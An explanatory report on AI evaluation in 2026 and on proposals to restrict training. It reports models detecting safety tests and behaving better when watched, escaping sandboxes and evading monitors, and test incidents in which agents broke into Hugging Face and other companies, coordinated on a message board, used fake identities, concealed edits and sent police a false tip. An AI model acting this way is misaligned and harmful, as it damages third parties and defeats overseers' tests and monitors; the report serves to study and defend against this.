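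Realism matters in a different way for alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has an opportunity not to. A model that recognises such a test might behave well only because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) discuss both possibilities in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest version did best.

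Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so their results show whether models can recognise a test, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted. In AISI's tests, some models now consider it nearly every time. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a Singapore-based laboratory, also found this ability in several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that they adjusted their behaviour. An outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026).

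A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently, and the evidence on how much the suspicion affects behaviour is mixed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. More recent models may be different. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

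Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, on transcripts from its behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced something the model chose to do, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published little about whether this influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to know how far to discount a good test result.

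Testers have tried to solve the problem by making tests more realistic. This carries little risk for chatbots, because a tester can take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write another. Agents are harder to test realistically because their commands need to produce results.

AISI tried a fully simulated version after the July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 invented hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. A tool built around another AI model made up a plausible result for each command, and none of the commands ran on a real machine. The researchers then counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, such as a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software.

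Nobody could get hurt in this version, but some of the models noticed that it wasn't real. GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%. The other six models each did so in under 10%. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, which the exercise's own rules prohibited, but it might have behaved differently if it had believed the target was real. The researchers left Astra out of another set of experiments for this reason.

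The newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 and were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at spotting the test.

Models also mistake real people for simulated ones. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described a real software maintainer as a simulated character and carried on with its attack. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because his or her project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers rewrote the model's notes to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With enough of these changes, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person.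 It still continued the attack in every run they observed.

Telling a model what is real is therefore a poor substitute for controlling what it can reach. After the incident, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That is sensible, but AISI still faces the original difficulty of building an environment that is both sealed and convincing.

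### The case for looking before release

METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made an early and influential case that concern about a model should begin before its release. In January 2025, most companies' safety policies centred on tests before public release. METR pointed out that this approach comes from products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company.

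METR described three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Thieves could steal the weights and use the model harmfully. Employees could misuse it, and METR thought society probably wouldn't want a few people deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems. The model could also pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers, possibly during training. A test just before release comes too late to prevent the last two if staff have been using the model for months, and testing does little to prevent theft whenever it is done.

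METR still wanted companies to test models before release, which it considered probably necessary for preventing misuse by customers. But it wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to secure the weights of their existing models before building more powerful ones. It also asked for internal monitoring, more disclosure and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

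At the time this argument was mainly hypothetical, and METR cited no case in which a model had caused such harm. By July 2026 there was a case, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. The following week Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quoted Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Hobbhahn expected a capable model with bad goals to cause harm during training or internal tests. His claim goes further than METR's. It is persuasive about harm that a model causes on its own initiative, but less so about harm that customers cause with a model's help.

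### When a test is more like a simulation

There are good objections to treating every AI test as though it were an attack, and each of them is right about some tests.

Every sandbox relies on the principle that a capability can't do harm if it can't reach anything. This works best when the model's commands never run, as in AISI's simulated exercises. It also works when a model attacks a practice server with no outside connection, provided that the sandbox holds. It offers much less protection when a test includes internet access. Developers have also used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the systems that evaluated those same models, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. A model in that position can affect its own results without leaving the sandbox.

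Another problem with hacking tests is that the skill being tested also helps a model escape the sandbox. AISI measured this in simulated sandboxes, where a monitor could see a model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Even with its safeguards off, the model refused to try in 64% of runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that better sandboxes help but that it is hard for people to build one that can hold something much smarter than they are.

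Question-and-answer tests are close to simulations. If a tester asks a multiple-choice question about virology, the model returns a letter, and the test is safe without a sandbox. Such tests are common. Of the 413 test transcripts that Li and colleagues collected, 315 were chat-style and only 98 involved an agent using tools. A test that asks for a written answer is less like a simulation, because correct instructions for making a weapon are dangerous no matter who reads them. And a model that knows how an attack works may be unable to carry one out, so a developer can't learn everything it needs to know about an agent from these tests.

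People also object that misuse requires users, and an unreleased model has hardly any. METR accepts most of this. In its early work, AISI likewise defended testing before deployment because deployment brings "a step change in prospective risk exposure", though it thought a more sophisticated approach would test throughout a model's life. The objection holds for tests of whether a model could help a member of the public build a weapon or commit fraud, as long as only trusted testers can use it. It doesn't apply if the model is stolen, employees misuse it, or it acts in ways nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a catastrophe caused by misalignment is less likely to come from external use than from internal use.

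For some purposes, researchers can study weaker models instead, much as weapons scientists study plutonium that can't sustain a chain reaction. They can use a weaker model to check whether the scoring works and to catch obvious holes in a sandbox before putting a stronger model in it. They can also forecast broad trends in ability from the results of existing models, as METR recommends. Training compute is another rough guide, though AISI has acknowledged that relying on it could miss some dangerous systems.

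Weaker models are a poor guide to how stronger ones will behave. In AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Nobody could have predicted the next figure in either series from the earlier ones. AISI's study of cheating also found no clear relationship with capability, and AISI suspects that the details of how each developer trains its models matter more. Physicists can calculate how a larger piece of plutonium will behave from measurements on a smaller one, but AI researchers have no comparable theory, so they have to run a new model to learn how it behaves.

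## AI tests that reached real systems in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had acted on other people's computers or websites. OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox that had no direct internet access. In the other cases, the models already had internet access, which the testers had left open by mistake or provided on purpose.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

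Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a flag. The models ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through a service on OpenAI's internal network. As is usual in such tests, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI never meant to release.

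The models got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service. They also used the service as a message board, though OpenAI had meant them to work independently. The difficulty of the tasks probably contributed. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck seldom gave up. They looked for answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might host some.

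Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service. OpenAI reports that the agents took full control of at least one server, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used credentials found on the public internet to enter four accounts on other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

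None of this raised the agents' scores. Most of them already had the correct flag, because public code for the test makes it easy to work out. They kept looking for a proper solution because they had read that the test also checks whether a model exploited the intended flaw, though OpenAI's version had no such check.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the break-in, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He is probably right about its goal, but some agents recognised that they were going too far. One noted that the real Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". A few read the message board and refused to take part.

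Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, by which time agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models on July 20 and disclosed its role the next day.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier chances to intervene, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package service. After finding that someone or something had taken over the service, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed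 testing on July 7. Agents were back on the internet on July 8.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review can therefore offer little evidence about why staff let the earlier warnings pass.

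After the July 19 alarm, OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs. It then encrypted the research model's weights and cut off researchers' access to them, and it paused some training.

### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. The review found three incidents involving six runs, all of them capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills for several developers. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

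In four of the runs, the exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's web address. When Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't get what it needed from the practice target, it found the real company and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In at least one run it also deleted a user's account. The model recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason.

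Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the public registry that supplies most Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before the registry removed it. All 15 probably belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One system leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

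The third incident involved an internal research model whose practice target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model looked for another target, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it recognised the company as real, but when Anthropic replayed the transcript from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

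A fourth incident was discovered in August, in transcripts that the July search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut itself off from its practice target. According to Anthropic, it tried to quit, but another configuration error kept the exercise running, and seven later attempts to quit also failed. Before reaching its text limit, it gained administrator access to an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information.

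Irregular had a similar case with an OpenAI model, in which the fictional target's name again matched a real web address and the environment was again connected to the internet by mistake. According to OpenAI (2026), the model broke into the real website and used credentials it found to operate it. When Irregular reported the incident, it had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way. The description is so close to the Opus 4.7 case that both models may have been doing the same exercise. Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents at other labs that used the same environment. A single mistake at a testing company can affect every developer that relies on it.

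### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two simulated company networks. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access. In ten of the runs, AISI found 19 actions that it had not authorized. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in one run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs.

The most serious actions came in an attack on a software maintainer, which AISI later used as the basis for its simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the people who ran the project, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

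Mythos 5 also left public messages inviting other agents on the same exercise to reuse its accounts, and later agents did. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's model had left in public, and that it put attack code on a server open to anyone on the internet. There is no sign that any outside system contacted the server.

AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. It had told the models which networks to attack and named some systems that were off limits, but had not told them what they could do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in runs where the instructions were correct.

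On July 28, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour. Later that day it disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons. The alert came from general network security, and AISI had no monitoring that followed the tests as they ran.

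### A false tip to the police

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions, this time on public websites that its models were meant to visit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page about an unsolved killing had a police tip form, which the model used to send a false tip. The test's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit filling in forms.

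Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect. The message went to spam and the police did not investigate it, so it did little practical harm, though a false lead in a murder case could easily have done more. The same disclosure described Claude models exploiting flaws in outside servers and bypassing restrictions to reach paid data.

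### Detection and pauses

| Incident | When it happened | When the tester found it | How |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Break-in July 11–13 | July 19–20 | Alert about activity on OpenAI's own network |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | July 23–24 | Search of old transcripts |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Gathering transcripts to share with METR |
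| AISI | July 25–28 | July 28 | Alert about outgoing data |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | Anthropic's test logs |

Anthropic took far longer than the others to find its incidents. Of the three organisations in its July report, it had managed to reach two, and neither had detected the activity. The Philadelphia police also learned of the false tip from Anthropic. The police called the delay "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticised the company for taking two months.

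Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives September 28 as the date Anthropic found the tip. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported finding no other incidents as severe as the first four in its search of 481 million transcripts. The tip may well count as less severe, but finding it so late suggests that other minor incidents have gone unnoticed, at Anthropic and elsewhere.

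All the testers paused some of their work. Anthropic stopped every cybersecurity evaluation on July 23, the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It restarted its internal tests after adding a monitor that can block an action, end the run and alert a person. By the end of August it had also let outside partners resume, provided they followed new rules. Irregular paused the evaluations in its faulty environment, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. After the police tip, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

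Most of these pauses lasted weeks. Developers need test results to decide what safeguards a new model requires, so it is hard for them to pause testing for long while continuing development.

### How often a test might go wrong

Anthropic's July review is the only one of these disclosures that allows a rough estimate of the rate over many runs. Six of 141,006 runs were affected, or about 1 in 23,500. If every run has the same small chance *p* of going wrong, the chance of at least one such run in *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That is about 35% for 10,000 runs and 88% for 50,000. These run counts are realistic, since Anthropic repeats its cyber evaluations many thousands of times. A trial of 500 runs would have only about a 2% chance of revealing the problem.

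The runs were not independent, although the formula treats them as if they were. Four of the six incidents came from one flawed scenario, in which any run that got stuck might find the same real company. Counting that scenario once leaves three incidents, or 1 in 47,000 runs, and lowers the two probabilities to about 19% and 65%.

Three incidents are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 230,000. That interval is probably too narrow, because all three incidents happened in one company's environments and resulted from the same misunderstanding. The July count was incomplete because the search missed the transcripts containing the January incident.

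The rate also depends heavily on the set-up. In AISI's tests, with a hard task and open internet access, ten of 122 runs went out of bounds, or about 8%. At that rate, an incident would be more likely than not within ten runs. AISI counted some fairly minor actions, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with Anthropic's. In a sandbox with no way out, the rate should be zero however many times the test runs. The 1-in-23,500 figure is therefore a poor guide to the rate in the next testing programme, but it does show that a fault too rare to appear in a small trial can become likely at full scale.

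### Operational failure or a form of use

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. The testers had prompted the models to attack and had wrongly told them that they had no internet access. On this reading, the testers can correct their mistakes by closing the internet connection, checking that it is closed, stating what is off limits and setting solvable tasks.

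Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. It also replayed part of the internal research model's run, adding an instruction that let the model quit without penalty if its environment had failed. From the point where its target went down, the model quit within four turns every time.

OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. It already had a monitor that reads models' reasoning but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the monitor's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

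By September, Anthropic had partly changed its mind. It now thought its models had also behaved badly, by interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue and by being willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

Anthropic took the tool results that Mythos 5 had received during the package attack and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the attack, Mythos 5's output had clearly identified them as such in about 1% of cases.

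Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge the possibility, but barely changed its actions. It abandoned its original upload only when the tool output included an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of the replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

Anthropic also tried to reproduce the behaviour in simulated exercises where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than a normal test would produce, because the AI system running each exercise was trying to draw out bad behaviour. The two newer models did serious harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment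 was fake. But configuration alone can't easily explain the large gap between Mythos 5 and its successors, because all three models were given the same kind of exercise. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

Training may correct some of this. Anthropic left some exercises out of Mythos 5's training, including ones that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It now considers the omission a mistake, and a version it trained on more of these exercises showed less biased reasoning.

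A test like this can also be read as a form of use. The models ran at full strength, without the usual filters, against companies that had never agreed to take part. For the company whose user data Opus 4.7 downloaded, it makes little difference whether the attack came from an Anthropic customer or an Anthropic test. Anthropic found that its hacking filters would have stopped each of the three incidents it checked, but they would also have blocked the exercise almost as soon as it began.

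Monitoring is a more promising fix because a monitor can let a model attack its practice target and step in only when the model goes elsewhere. Anthropic reports that its new live monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. But another of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to treat them as simulated too. When researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

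The operational reading is persuasive for the incidents in Irregular's environments, which a closed connection would have prevented. It is weaker for OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox, repaired it after the first takeover, and still failed to contain its agents for more than a day after testing resumed. It also doesn't fit AISI's case very well, because the internet access that Mythos 5 misused was part of the design.

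The police tip is the hardest case to separate from ordinary use. Anthropic already sold Claude Haiku 4.5 to businesses, the websites were public, and nobody had asked the model to hack anything. A customer could have given it the same task, and the police would have received the same tip with its invented witness.

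## Restricting training

A restriction on training is the only one that takes effect before the dangerous model exists. If the model is never trained, nobody can steal its weights, staff can't misuse them, and no test can reach a third party's server. The government also doesn't have to decide whether running the model counts as study or use, which is the hard question at every later stage. The scientists who oppose creating mirror bacteria reason in much the same way, and they accept the same drawback, that nobody can directly study what hasn't been made.

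Large training runs are fairly easy to detect. A company needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of which come from a few suppliers, and a site that draws as much electricity as a town. A finished model is much easier to hide, since its weights fit on a handful of hard drives.

### Counting the computation

Most proposals pick out the training runs they want to restrict by how much computation each one uses, usually called compute. A common rule of thumb is:

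training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, so the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

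Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion (10^12) active parameters on 20 trillion (2 × 10^13) tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is just above 10^26, a common threshold in American laws and bills. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, peaks at about 10^15 such operations a second but in practice reaches perhaps 40% of that. At that speed, the run would take 50,000 H100s about ten weeks.

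A company can calculate its training compute before it starts, and an inspector can later check the figure against the number of chips and the dates. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. This modest claim is probably right, because much of what makes a model dangerous isn't reflected in its training compute.

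The formula covers pretraining but not reinforcement learning, which comes later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes a disagreement about whether a threshold should include reinforcement learning and the computing a model uses when it runs. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, counts reinforcement learning and later modifications towards its limit of 10^26 operations. Without such a clause, a company could stay under the limit by stopping pretraining at 9 × 10^25 operations and continuing to develop the model through those later stages.

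Running a finished model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the model in the example made a thousand attempts at a hacking problem, using ten million tokens each time, it would need 2 × 10^22 operations, about one six-thousandth of its training compute. Making that many attempts could still be what allows it to solve the problem.

Better algorithms gradually make any fixed compute threshold weaker. Some published estimates suggest that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in two years and 4 × 10^24 in three.

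Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens of such answers would take 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the first model's total. The small model wouldn't match the stronger one, but it might come much closer than one would expect from its training compute.

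### Forecasts and checkpoints

Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for what a model will be able to do, which nobody knows exactly before the training run. Developers can forecast fairly well from smaller runs how accurately a large model will predict text. It is much harder to forecast whether the same model will be able to work its way through a company's network, and AISI got noticeably different results when it tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview for this ability. A rule against training models with dangerous capabilities therefore has to rely on a forecast or on tests of checkpoints during training.

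If the rule relied on a forecast, the company would predict the model's abilities before training it, and a regulator would refuse permission if the predicted abilities were too dangerous. A company that wants permission has a reason to guess low. Even an honest company could underestimate the model's abilities and break the rule by accident. The regulator could demand a safety margin, but would have to guess how large to make it.

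Testing checkpoints during training replaces the guess about a model's capabilities with a measurement, but a test can detect a capability only once the company has a model that possesses it. The rule can then require the company to stop training, lock up the weights or delete them, but it is too late to prevent the company from making the model.

The test may also miss the capability, because a checkpoint from halfway through pretraining may show little about how well the model would later act as an agent. To find out, testers would have to train a copy with some reinforcement learning, which means doing a small amount of the training that the rule restricts. The original run might have to pause while they did this.

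Money is a weaker objection to stopping for tests. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the ten-week run costs about $170 million, and leaving the chips idle for a week costs about $17 million. The company could also use the chips for other work while it waited. It would probably care more about falling a week behind competitors who didn't have to stop.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

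In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House), which would restrict training by compute, by capability and by permit.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), that means a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks and those that someone could easily modify to do so. Without the provision on modification, a company could argue that its model falls outside the ban as long as the safeguards are on.

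The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about twice that many according to published estimates, so the pause would apply to far more than the few strongest models. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. If Congress declined to fund the department, the pause would stay in place.

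After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). They would also have to give the head of the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026). The department could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology develops.

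An adjustable threshold is a sensible response to improving algorithms, but it gives one official a lot of power. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, is more cautious. It sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and lets the energy secretary propose another definition, which Congress would have to approve, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. This would protect companies from sudden changes, but the threshold could be well out of date before Congress votes. The developers the bill covers include anyone who takes steps to start a training run, according to the text published by the U.S. Congress.

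The strictest part of the Sanders-Casar bill applies regardless of compute. It lists six "superintelligence precursor" traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) explains. The traits include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, being able to modify its own functions, and being able "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The ban on deployment covers internal as well as external use.

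Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw models companies already have. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list. The bill's wording seems to support the objection, since "automate" is much less open to dispute than "greatly accelerate".

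The ban on possession also makes dangerous capabilities difficult to study. If a company trains a model, tests a checkpoint and discovers that it can help design a pathogen, the test has shown that the company possesses a forbidden system. Criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so the company's liability might depend on how seriously it took the risk before the training run, which is again a question about forecasts. A company might therefore prefer not to test thoroughly.

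Sanders and Casar envisaged the new agency monitoring models at every stage and supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, which implies that someone would hold a model with those capabilities for a while. For this to work, the law would need to protect a company that finds a listed trait, reports it promptly and secures the weights.

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and ten-year bans from working in the industry. According to the summary, companies could also face the "corporate death penalty".

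Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti reported in September that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats have since won a majority, and Wilkins says the bill is gaining support, though it isn't clear whether moderate Democrats will back it. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" that would cover only AI that builds better AI.

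### Treaties and emergency stops

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, has drafted a treaty with much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bases its limits on the number of operations used in training because this is relatively easy to define and measure. The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 with monitoring.

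The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training of models that existed before the treaty. Many of these models have public weights, so nobody could realistically stop people from running them, but the limit is meant to prevent large modifications. For a model with a trillion active parameters, 10^23 operations would allow training on about 17 billion tokens, which is a tiny fraction of its pretraining but still enough for a good deal of experimenting.

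The draft treats models trained at the 10^22 scale as apparently harmless so far, but warns that research progress could make models of that scale dangerous. An international technical body would follow developments and adjust the thresholds. Its staff could see the data companies use in monitored training runs, and logging and other controls would protect trade secrets, personal information and classified material.

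A separate article of the draft treaty restricts research into better algorithms. This follows from the arithmetic above, since a fixed limit stops working within a few years unless that research slows down too. But bans in other fields usually don't restrict this kind of study, and inspectors would find an algorithm far harder to detect than a data centre because an algorithm is an idea.

Lower limits are also harder to enforce. The table below shows how long 1,000 H100s would take to reach each threshold, assuming they run at 40% of their top speed.

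| Operations | Where the figure appears | Time on 1,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 | Draft treaty: monitoring begins | 7 hours |
| 10^23 | Draft treaty: limit on further training of existing models | 3 days |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty: limit on new training runs | 4 weeks |
| 10^25 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | 9½ months |
| 10^26 | S. 2938 and SB 53 | 8 years |

A thousand chips would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre, so inspectors could no longer rely on satellite pictures or electricity bills and would have to track the chips themselves. Visible hardware helps inspectors most with the largest runs and hardly at all with the smallest ones in the table.

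In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, bills introduced by individual members of parliament very rarely become law.

Other proposals leave ordinary training unrestricted and prepare for something going wrong. On December 7, 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would ensure there are emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, licensed outside reviewers would assess the safety frameworks of the largest developers. They would look for "catastrophic risk", which,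 in the text from the Office of Rep. Trahan, can come from developing or storing a model as well as from deploying it.

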